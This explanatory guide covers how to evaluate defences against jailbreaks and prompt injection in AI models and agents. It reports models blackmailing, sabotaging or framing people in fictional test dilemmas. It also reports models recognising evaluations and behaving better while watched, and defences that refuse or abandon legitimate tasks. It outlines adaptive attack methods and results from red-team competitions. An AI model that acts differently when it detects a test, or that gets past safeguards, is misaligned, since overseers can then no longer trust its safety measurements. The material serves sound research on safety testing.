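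Testers should then raise the attacker's budget until the success rate levels off. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the limit of 800. Jain and colleagues allowed 15 rounds. Their success rates rose from 0–1% after the first round to between 7.9% and 16.8% after the last, depending on the model under attack. The rates were still rising when the rounds ran out, so the final figures don't show how high they could have gone.

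Extra rounds help partly because they give the attacker more attempts, so testers should check that the attacker is also adapting. Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies with attackers that could not, giving both 15 tries. The attackers with this memory succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it succeeded in none.

A flat curve from a single run can mislead. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an automatic attacker try to extract secrets from a chatbot's system prompt, with ten attacks per round. One defence, which placed security rules at both ends of the prompt, leaked only small fragments for most of the campaign, then leaked nearly everything in round 277. Other defences also failed suddenly after long quiet periods. A curve averaged over many goals,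 with several independent runs, is a better guide to whether attackers have run out of ideas.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that an attack is failing because of its own flaws. Attackers who know more do worse than those who know less, a bigger budget doesn't bring more success, or random guessing beats a sophisticated method. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the first sign in a test of Progent, which checks each action an agent tries to take against fixed rules outside the model. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Someone who knows about the defence can still use the old attacks, so a strong adaptive attacker should have managed at least 4.2%.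 Narisetty and colleagues are rightly cautious about the result, which comes from one handwritten attack on a small model.

Testers also need more than one kind of attack. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker found alone, though the pool also had three times the budget. The choice of attack can also change a comparison between models. In Franco's tests, a one-shot attack that rephrases requests persuasively succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, an 18-fold difference. Under tree search the rates were 5.02% and 8.75%, less than a twofold difference. Franco used a different attacking model against each, which may explain part of either gap.

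When testers run several attacks, the natural summary is the share of goals that at least one attack achieved, and they should calculate it the same way with and without the defence. A simpler option is to report the strongest attack in each class, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) does for several defences on a small open model. The strongest static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 points. On a second model the gap was 11.5 points, so testers can't work out an adaptive rate by adding a standard correction to a static one.

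At least some of the attackers should be people. Nasr and colleagues compared people with automatic search on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. Search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each combination and search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than search, and the other two did worse than search. A few volunteers therefore can't replace a good automatic attack, but a large group with an incentive finds attacks that the automatic one misses.

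The share of contest entries that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. In the same contest, 9.3% of entries beat Gemini 2.5 Flash when the PromptGuard detector was off and 23.8% when it was on. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Prizes went to the shortest successful prompts, so participants had a reason to keep resubmitting trimmed versions of an attack that already worked, and each one counted as another success. Whether anyone succeeded, and after how many attempts, is more informative.

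Re-checking successes by hand matters even more for adaptive attacks than for static ones, because an attacker that learns from a score will also learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automatic attackers had learned to get high scores with a trick that was no evidence of a weakness in the defence, and they checked every success manually to exclude such cases.

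In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8 in Franco's study, an attacking model repeatedly revised its prompt, guided by an automatic scorer. A panel of judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the scorer flagged. The confirmed success rate was 7.7%, which implies a rate of about 49% by the scorer's count alone. Inspectors should read each response to the end. Roughly a fifth of the confirmed successes that Franco sampled for one attack on Fable 5.1 opened like a refusal or a warning, but most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted.

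### How strong an attacker to assume

A developer might object that few real attackers have this much skill, time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Someone deciding whether to deploy a defence also needs to know how much effort it takes to break. On Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of queries before search first succeeded from 13 to 46, excluding cases where search never succeeded. This could be a serious obstacle for an attacker who loses an account after 20 suspicious messages.

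A sensible evaluation limits what the attacker can access and how often, as the threat model requires, but still lets the attacker adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) does this for agents that browse the web. Its adaptive attacker knows a defence's prompts and decision rules but can't access the model's weights, and gets at most ten rounds of feedback. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't refute a defence, though it may show that the threat model was too narrow to be useful.

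Another objection is that most attackers are not adaptive, and static tests do have some value for judging a defence against such attackers. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in an archive of the public web that adds two to three billion pages a month. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business or instructions to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. A defence that stops well-known attacks would probably stop many of these, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against opportunists.

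Google, however, found candidate pages by searching for common phrases from known injections, so it would have missed attackers who had learned to avoid them. The archive it searched also excludes most social media. Even within these limits, the number of malicious injections it found increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Static tests are also good at finding bad defences. If a defence fails against old, public attacks, an adaptive test is unnecessary. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such attacks necessary but not sufficient. A developer who publishes a static result should describe it as resistance to a named list of attacks.

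### Defences that hold

Some defences do survive adaptive attack. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells this kind of testing, tried nine configurations on a chatbot with three secrets in its system prompt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect the secrets eventually failed, as did a screen on the user's messages. The exception was output filtering, in which ordinary software blocks any response that contains text from the system prompt. Alone or combined with the other defences, it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

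The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge used almost the same rule as the filter. It counted a leak only when a response contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt, which the filter was built to block. If the model had revealed a secret in code or spelled it out letter by letter, both the filter and the judge would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also learned from this judge's scores, so it was not rewarded for finding such leaks. The experiment supports the claim that a filter reliably blocks exact copies of a known secret. To test whether secrets can leak in other forms, testers would need a judge that recognises those forms and an attacker that is rewarded for producing them.

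Other defences restrict what an agent can do even after an injection has fooled the model. Some make the agent settle its plan before it reads any outside material, so nothing in that material can add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these out of their study because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Their 12 defences are therefore not a fair sample of all defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for one such system, CaMeL, which completed 77% of its tasks under attack with no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop. The undefended agent completed 84%.

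How well these protections work depends on how they are implemented. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to agents that run commands on a computer, and neither version measurably reduced attack success. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations, but it does show that a good result for the original system doesn't automatically carry over to a simplified copy.

More rounds of the same attack will add little against a defence that relies on fixed rules, so testers should concentrate on cases the rules may not cover. For an agent that plans in advance, Nasr and colleagues suggest tasks in which the next action must depend on what the agent has just read, such as following the instructions in an email.

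## Ruling out other reasons for a low rate

A low attack success rate may not reflect safety, even when the attacks are strong, the requests are sound and the judge is accurate. The system may refuse or fail at nearly everything, harmful or not. It may lack the ability to do the harmful task. The model may detect the test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, or its developer may have trained it on the test. The attack success rate is much the same in all these cases, so testers have to take other measurements as well.

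### A system that refuses or breaks too much

A chatbot that refuses every message has an attack success rate of 0%. Less extreme defences can lower the rate in the same way. For example, a filter that blocks half of all messages at random also blocks half of the attacks that would have succeeded. Testers can check for this by sending harmless requests with the defence on and off, and seeing whether the system refuses more of them when it is on.

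The refusal rate and the attack results have to come from the same system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later set of classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The paper's abstract gives the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points a few lines apart, so a reader could easily attribute both to one system. Anthropic also applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons. That version refused about 1.74% of traffic, but the red-teamers had not targeted it.

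*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports both figures for the successor system. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. In a month-long trial alongside the live service, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

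| System | Result under attack | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers (2025) | Success of generated jailbreaks cut from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 points more than without them |
| Final system (2026) | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% |

The later paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, which is nearly eight times as high. The gap is much smaller when the older design uses new thresholds. Anthropic rebuilt it that way, and it refused 0.073% of traffic. The new system refuses slightly less than this rebuilt version and resists attack much better, with 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts instead of 0.019, though the 0.005 rests on a single discovery.

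Any classifier can stop more attacks if its developer lowers the score at which it blocks a message. To compare two defences fairly, evaluators should therefore set them to the same refusal rate before the attacks begin. When Anthropic compared the older design with the exchange classifier, it set each to refuse 0.1% of messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a defence is indiscriminate. Anthropic replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts and found that about 14% succeeded against the model without classifiers, compared with 0.5% with them. Blocking 44% of messages at random would have left about 8%, so the prototype must have been much better than random at picking out attacks. However, a filter that blocked every mention of chemistry might also have done well, and it would be useless to chemists. The harmless requests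 should therefore include many on the same subjects as the forbidden ones. Anthropic's improved classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than in general traffic.

Leaving a legitimate task undone is the agent equivalent of a needless refusal. *INFUSE* tested five defences on tasks and attacks where undefended agents were especially vulnerable. The most effective defence told the agent to follow only the user's original instruction and repeated this after every step. Across five models, it cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. With this defence, Gemma-3-12B completed 16.9 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks, while GPT-4o-mini completed 8.6 points more and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 42.4 points more. An injection can distract an agent from its work, so an agent that ignores it may get more done. Some of these differences could also arise because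 the defended and undefended runs didn't always cover the same tasks.

A defence can also damage usefulness without improving security. The benchmark's adaptation of Progent did little to stop attacks but cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 54% to 17%.

All these usefulness measurements come from runs in which the agent was under attack. INFUSE's attack-free runs used undefended agents, so they can't show how much a defence reduces usefulness when there is no attack. A complete test covers all four combinations of defence on or off and attack present or absent.

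An agent that gives up partway through a task may also look safe. INFUSE distinguishes agents that recognised an injection from those that lacked a permission, hit a genuine software error, or believed a false rule or error message that the attacker planted. In the last case, the attacker may have succeeded if the aim was to stop the work. In an earlier version of the data, the judge labelled 100 runs as refusals, and the user's task was unfinished in 98 of them. Testers should therefore report how often the agent both ignored the injection and finished the user's task.

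### A system that can't do the harmful task

A model can't fulfil a request if it doesn't understand it, lacks the necessary knowledge or runs out of time. Unlike refusals, these failures produce confused, off-topic or incomplete answers, and the refusal rate is low even though few attacks succeed.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether models understood the requests. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English, had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and sent all three versions to six models. Native speakers rated a sample of 2,160 responses, marking separately whether each was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

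Qwen3 32B gave harmful responses to 13% of the English requests and 1% of the Yoruba ones, but it understood 99% of the requests in English and only 8% in Yoruba. It refused just 1% of the Yoruba requests, so its low rate there is weak evidence of safety. With 120 rated responses per model and language, it understood about ten Yoruba requests and gave one harmful response. One in ten is close to the English rate, and ten requests are far too few to show any difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had a low success rate in Yoruba, 6%, but its rate is much better evidence of safety because it understood 92% of the requests and refused 55%.

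This kind of protection disappears as models improve. GPT-4o Mini understood 72% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful responses to 41%, compared with 18% of the English requests.

The ratings also show how hard it is to judge understanding from answers to harmful requests. The raters judged that GPT-4o Mini understood only 50% of the English requests, and it refused 47%. It surely understands English better than that, so the raters probably marked many short refusals as showing no understanding. In Yoruba, they rated 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses as harmful but only 8% as showing understanding, so the model gave some harmful responses to requests it had not understood. It sometimes just repeated the prompt, which may count as harmful when the prompt is abusive. A cleaner control is to send harmless requests of similar difficulty in the same language and check whether the model can answer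 them.

Developers can run a more direct control by attacking a version of the model with no safety training. Anthropic calls such versions "helpful-only", and its grader compared each jailbreak with their answers. In the human red teaming, a jailbreak had to earn at least half the average helpful-only score to count. This comparison measures how much of the model's ability the defence withholds, but it doesn't establish that the withheld answer would have been dangerous, because a weak model's helpful-only answers set a low standard.

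When Anthropic replayed the sample of red-teamers' prompts, the helpful-only model reached that standard on only about 16% of them, so the other 84% would have failed even without protection. Anthropic thinks this is likely because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 14% to 0.5%. This is still a relative reduction of 96%, but it is smaller than the fall from 100% that one would infer by assuming every prompt would have worked on an undefended model. For its later automated test, Anthropic discarded prompts that did not work on a helpful-only model, which partly explains why the undefended baseline there was as high as 86%.

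Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that break up a request and disguise the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

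An attack like the first may get past every safeguard and still yield a useless answer. A judge that requires accurate detail will count this as a failure, and testers may then wrongly credit the defence. The two attacks differ in how much they degrade the model's answers, which suggests that attackers could find others that degrade them less. Testers can measure this degradation as Anthropic did, by applying the same disguise to harmless questions with known answers.

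An agent's attack success rate may be low because a spending cap ended its runs early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the 19 models in INFUSE, 3.2%, but the researchers warn against reading this as robustness because a cap had cut its runs short. Other results also cast doubt on the figure. With no attack present, the judge found that Sonnet completed 62.5% of its tasks, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75%. Automatic checks for traces of a successful attack, such as an altered file, gave Sonnet a higher attack success rate of 11.4%, though such checks can mistake ordinary activity for an attack. A tester who suspects this problem should raise the cap or count only the runs in which the agent read the injection.

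Low ability doesn't always produce a low rate. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of INFUSE's tasks without an attack, yet its attack success rate was 29.9%, the third highest. An injected instruction may need only one command, while the user's task needs dozens. The automatic checks found evidence of a completed attack in 16.2% of its runs. Part of the difference between the two attack rates probably comes from attacks that the model tried but failed to carry out, so it helps to record attempts and completed harm separately.

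### A model that recognises the test

Harmful requests in a test often look artificial, so a model may infer that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model then refuses more often than it would in ordinary use, the test will underestimate the attack success rate. The easiest sign to observe is a remark about being tested in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

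In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led the model to mention being tested. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning treated it as a test of its safety. Overall, it refused 44.7% of the time. If mentioning a test caused the whole difference, the overall refusal rate would be about 10 points lower without those mentions.

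That is a big assumption, since an obviously dangerous request might prompt both a remark and a refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences about testing into reasoning that had contained none. Results differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. However, the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. According to its results section, sentences about safety testing made the model comply more, but according to its discussion, they made it refuse more. The experiment therefore can't show whether recognising a safety test lowers the attack success rate.

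Evidence from other models is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Aranguri and Bloom in which voiced awareness of being tested increased refusals by Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. It also cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that voiced awareness had little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models. A remark about testing is therefore a reason to investigate a result, but it doesn't prove the result is wrong.

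Deleting a model's remarks about being tested is a poor control. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning off just before such a remark and let Qwen3-32B continue, it made the same kind of remark again 66% of the time. Researchers have therefore tried to suppress recognition of tests inside the model. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Anthropic suppressed internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. Some of these features had become more prominent during alignment training, so the training that made the model look safer may also have made it better at spotting tests.

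Suppression can mislead as well, because it may weaken refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for units in a network that were unusually active or inactive while the model wrote about being tested. They then held 5,000 of these units at their average level from other passages. In their main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test before the intervention, depending on the model and the set of requests, and at most 1.4% did afterwards. Doing the same to randomly chosen units had little effect.

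In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals fell too, even among responses that would not have mentioned a test anyway. The loss of the written remarks explained only 4–10% of this fall. About half of it disappeared when the researchers left intact the part of the units' output that promotes refusal. The remainder may reflect recognition that the model doesn't put into words. If suppression raises an attack success rate from 5% to 25%, a large part of the 20-point increase may therefore come from damage to the model's ability to refuse, so the increase doesn't measure how much the model was behaving well for the test.

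Changing the test is safer than changing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool for this that simulates realistic deployment environments. Testers can also write each harmful request twice, once to read like a typical test question and once to read like a real user's message, without changing what it asks for. If attacks succeed equally often on both versions, recognizing the test probably isn't lowering the success rate much, unless the model recognizes both versions as tests.

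This check is especially important when comparing two versions of a model. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues examined OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Remarks about being tested were about equally common after the first two stages of its later training, but much more common after the last, which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. A tester who found a lower attack success rate in the final copy could easily mistake better recognition of tests for better safety. The problem may be growing, since *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a finding by the AI company Goodfire and AISI that such remarks are more common in newer open models.

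### A defence trained on the test

Developers train their models on the failures they find. If the training examples closely resemble the test, the model may learn how to behave in those situations and little else. Its score then improves sharply on that test but barely on tests of the same problem that look different.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) produced this pattern deliberately in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. These tests measure the model's own misbehaviour rather than an attacker's success, but a low rate raises the same question. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, the rate fell to 15%. Training on transcripts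 in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced the rate to 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, which looked for many other kinds of problems. A different set of training conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, matched the best result on the original test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also had the best overall score on the audit. The two models scored alike on the original test, though one behaved better in general.

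The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic had trained it on artificial dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on the test also makes remaining problems harder to detect, because the test score no longer reflects them. They still think such training makes sense for narrow faults, such as a particular jailbreak. A developer who fixes a jailbreak this way can fairly report that it no longer works, but shouldn't present the result as a general fall in attack success.

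Training a model on text about evaluations can change its score, even if the text doesn't include the test questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety tests without mentioning that they recognised a test. Since people publish a lot about AI tests, a developer might cause this effect by accident, and searching the training data for copied questions wouldn't reveal it.

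To control for training on the test material, testers can use goals that played no part in training and measure the attack success rate on them before and after. Suppose attacks succeed on 40% of the goals in a public test before training and 4% afterwards. On newly written goals of the same kind, the rates are 35% and 28%. The rate falls 36 points on the public test but only 7 points on the new goals. Testers need the rate before training on the new goals too, because those goals might be harder or easier than the public ones.

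Test attacks that differ from the training data only in wording may still be too similar to it. For the original Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and text changes that it had not used to expand the training data. For the successor, it tested classifiers on conversations from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. Separating the data by person is stricter than separating it by prompt, since one attacker's prompts are often variations on a single idea.

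Even careful developers can end up tuning a defence on the test set. The successor combines the scores of two classifiers, and in one experiment Anthropic chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the tuning probably had little effect. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing such settings on one set of attacks and reporting the result on another.

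## Choosing tests that separate one safety method from another

A developer choosing between two safety methods learns most from attacks that succeed against one and fail against the other. A test may consist mostly of attacks that do equally well against both, and these don't help with the choice, even if the requests are sound and the judge is accurate.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Suppose a tester runs the same 100 attacks against methods A and B. Sixty fail against both, 25 succeed against both, 5 succeed only against A, and 10 succeed only against B. The attack success rate is 30% for A and 35% for B, but only 15 attacks had different results for the two methods, and chance could easily produce a 5–10 split. Adding 1,000 crude attacks that fail against both would lower both rates to about 3% without making the comparison any more certain.

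Every safety method looks good on a test where nearly all attacks fail (a floor effect) and bad on one where nearly all succeed (a ceiling effect). The static attack on GPT-5 Mini produced an extreme floor effect, since it never worked, with or without a defence.

Some public safety tests show a floor effect, meaning that attack success rates are close to zero for most models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, report that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts in Anthropic Red Team, a public set of human-written attacks. (They call this a ceiling effect because they count safe responses instead of successful attacks.) On AIR-Bench 2024, a harder set, none of 82 models exceeded 95%.

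Testers who pick the strongest attacks to avoid success rates near zero can end up with rates too high to separate models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) used four small open models, the development models, to generate a large pool of jailbreak prompts, then tried sets of 500 on ten other models. It measured "separability", the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. A random 500 prompts succeeded 53.1% of the time on average and separated 39 of the 45 pairs (86.7%). The 500 prompts that had beaten the most development models succeeded 81.8% of the time but separated only 32 pairs. HarmBench's own requests succeeded 18.4% of the time and separated 34.

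A middling success rate doesn't guarantee good separation, though. With attacks spread over several turns of conversation, random prompts succeeded 46.0% of the time and separated 31 pairs, while the strongest prompts succeeded 77.5% of the time and separated 32. Testers therefore have to measure how well their attacks separate systems.

### How much a failed attack proves

Kaur defines discrimination by two probabilities:

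- q₁ is the chance that a testing procedure elicits harm from an unsafe system;
- q₀ is the chance that the same procedure elicits harm from an acceptable system.

The tester has to decide what counts as unsafe and as acceptable. If the procedure then fails to elicit harm, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

A red-team campaign is a series of attempts in which the attacker learns from each reply. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A tester who initially saw a 50% chance that it was unsafe should lower that to 10%.

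Kaur expresses this in bits. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds, and three bits change them by a factor of eight. A factor of nine is 3.17 bits, because 2 to the power 3.17 is 9. Bits are convenient because they can be added across independent campaigns. Two failed campaigns of this kind give 6.34 bits, a factor of 81.

| q₁ (unsafe system) | q₀ (acceptable system) | Evidence from one failure | Evidence from one success |
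|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.14 bits | 3.32 bits |

The rates in the first three rows are Kaur's illustrative figures and don't come from any real test. The last row applies the same formula to a weak attack.

An attacker's failure against a system is evidence that the system is acceptable only if the attacker beats acceptable systems less often than unsafe ones. If it beats 90% of both, a failure gives no evidence either way. If it beats 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns give 2.92 bits of evidence, which is less than a single failure gives when the rates are 90% and 10%. A tester who knows only that a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems can't tell which of the first three rows applies.

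The weak attack in the last row could belong in a search for flaws, but a developer shouldn't cite its failures as proof of safety.

Kaur warns that a campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, counting them as 100 independent trials at 3.17 bits each would greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial requires starting again with a different attacker or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

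### Trying the attacks on known systems

Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a system known to be unsafe. For a test of defences, the obvious choice is the same model with the defences switched off, provided attackers can get harmful output from it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them, and without that rate a reader can't tell how strongly a clean result supports a claim of safety.

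A few campaigns give only a rough estimate of q₁. If nine out of ten succeed on the positive control, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to over 99%. With q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign could then provide anywhere from 1 bit of evidence to more than 8. The control may also be easier to attack than the system under test. If only the system under test recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the measured q₁ will be too high.

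q₀ is harder to estimate because it requires a system that the tester already accepts as safe enough. One option is a system that has held up against strong attackers under the same threat model. Where no such system exists, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which gives a lower limit for the evidence. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is at most 0.5, for example, a failed campaign is worth at least 2.3 bits.

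The tester should then run each candidate attack several times on both controls. An attack that never works on the positive control is at the floor, and the tester can drop it. The tester should examine any attack that works equally often on both, because the request may be harmless or the judge may be wrong. If the harm is real, the "acceptable" system may have a serious flaw, and deleting the attack would hide it.

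The attacks that remain should vary in difficulty. If they are all just hard enough to test a developer's current defence, a much better defence will stop every one of them, and the test won't show whether another is better still.

### Choosing items with item response theory

Item response theory, which examiners developed for tests of people, gives a more precise way to choose. It treats each attack or request as an exam question and a safe response as a correct answer. In the version that the safety studies below use, the chance that a system responds safely is

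P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the system's safety and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When θ equals b, a safe response is as likely as an unsafe one. The number a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of a safe response rises as θ increases.

Suppose two systems have safety levels (θ) of 0.5 and 1.5, and a test item has a difficulty (b) of 1. If the item's discrimination (a) is 2, the systems respond safely 27% and 73% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 44% and 56%, so the item barely distinguishes them. If we treat the first system as unsafe and the second as acceptable, a safe response gives 1.44 bits of evidence that a system is acceptable rather than unsafe when a is 2, and 0.36 bits when a is 0.5.

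The information that an item gives about a system is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that the system handles the item safely. It is greatest when P is 50% and shrinks as P approaches 0% or 100%. An item that a system handles safely 98% of the time gives about 8% of the information that it would give at 50%. Because discrimination is squared, an item with an a of 2 gives as much information as sixteen items with an a of 0.5 at the same P.

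Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. After they dropped items on which all the models behaved alike, discrimination among the remaining items varied about tenfold within each benchmark. They also tried adaptive testing, in which a program picks each item based on how the model did on the previous ones. On three benchmarks, ten items chosen this way estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on most benchmarks.

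Spagliardi and colleagues found a similar pattern with six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 ranked ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items). On HarmBench, random selection did as well as the sophisticated methods. A team that will run a test only once may therefore not need item response theory, and Spagliardi and colleagues advise such a team to run the full set.

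Their results also support choosing items as a group. Taking the 51 items from Anthropic Red Team with the most individual information gave a correlation of only 0.68 with the full ranking. Choosing each item for what it added to those already chosen gave 0.87. They also tried taking items from four bands of difficulty in turn. On SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice set, this raised the correlation for 68 items from 0.68 to 0.84. Elsewhere it made little difference or did slightly worse, so the reason to include a range of difficulty is partly to keep the test useful for future systems.

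Estimates of discrimination can be badly wrong when they are based on few systems. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model to half of their systems, took the 25 AdvBench items that looked most discriminating, and checked them on the other half. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, because some had separated the systems in the first half well only by chance. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. A team with five defences and no outside data can't fit such a model reliably, and would do better to compare success rates on the two controls.

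The model also assumes that a single number can describe a system's safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Systems that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Items from these two sets therefore shouldn't go into one scale.

Item response theory can't add information that the test lacks. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that it spreads the 67 models at the floor over a wide range of estimated safety. For example, it places two models with safe-response rates of 95.7% and 99.9% far apart. But on 1,000 prompts those rates mean 43 failures and one, so the odds of failure already differ greatly. The second model's estimate still depends on a single failure.

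A fitted model can also help find faulty items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses one to flag probable labelling errors in tests of AI judges. In a red-team test, an attack may likewise be faulty if it succeeds more often against the safest systems than against the least safe.

Both safety studies compared models on fixed prompts. Extending the method to defences and adaptive attacks is reasonable, but neither study tested this.

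### Attacks from the Gray Swan competition

The source of the attacks affects which systems they can separate. The best evidence comes from the prompt-injection competition that CAISI helped to analyse, which is reported in full in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The security company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool, and 464 participants attacked agents running on 13 models. To succeed, an injection had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of this out of its final message to the user.

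The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Gemini therefore did 17 times worse than Opus 4.5 when measured by attempts, but about three times worse when measured by scenarios.

Unequal effort could distort either comparison. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models faced 130 to 160 people. However, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and people could switch models freely. Dziemian and colleagues think the ranking mainly reflects differences between the models. That seems right for large gaps, but a small gap could easily come from a few skilled attackers choosing one model over another.

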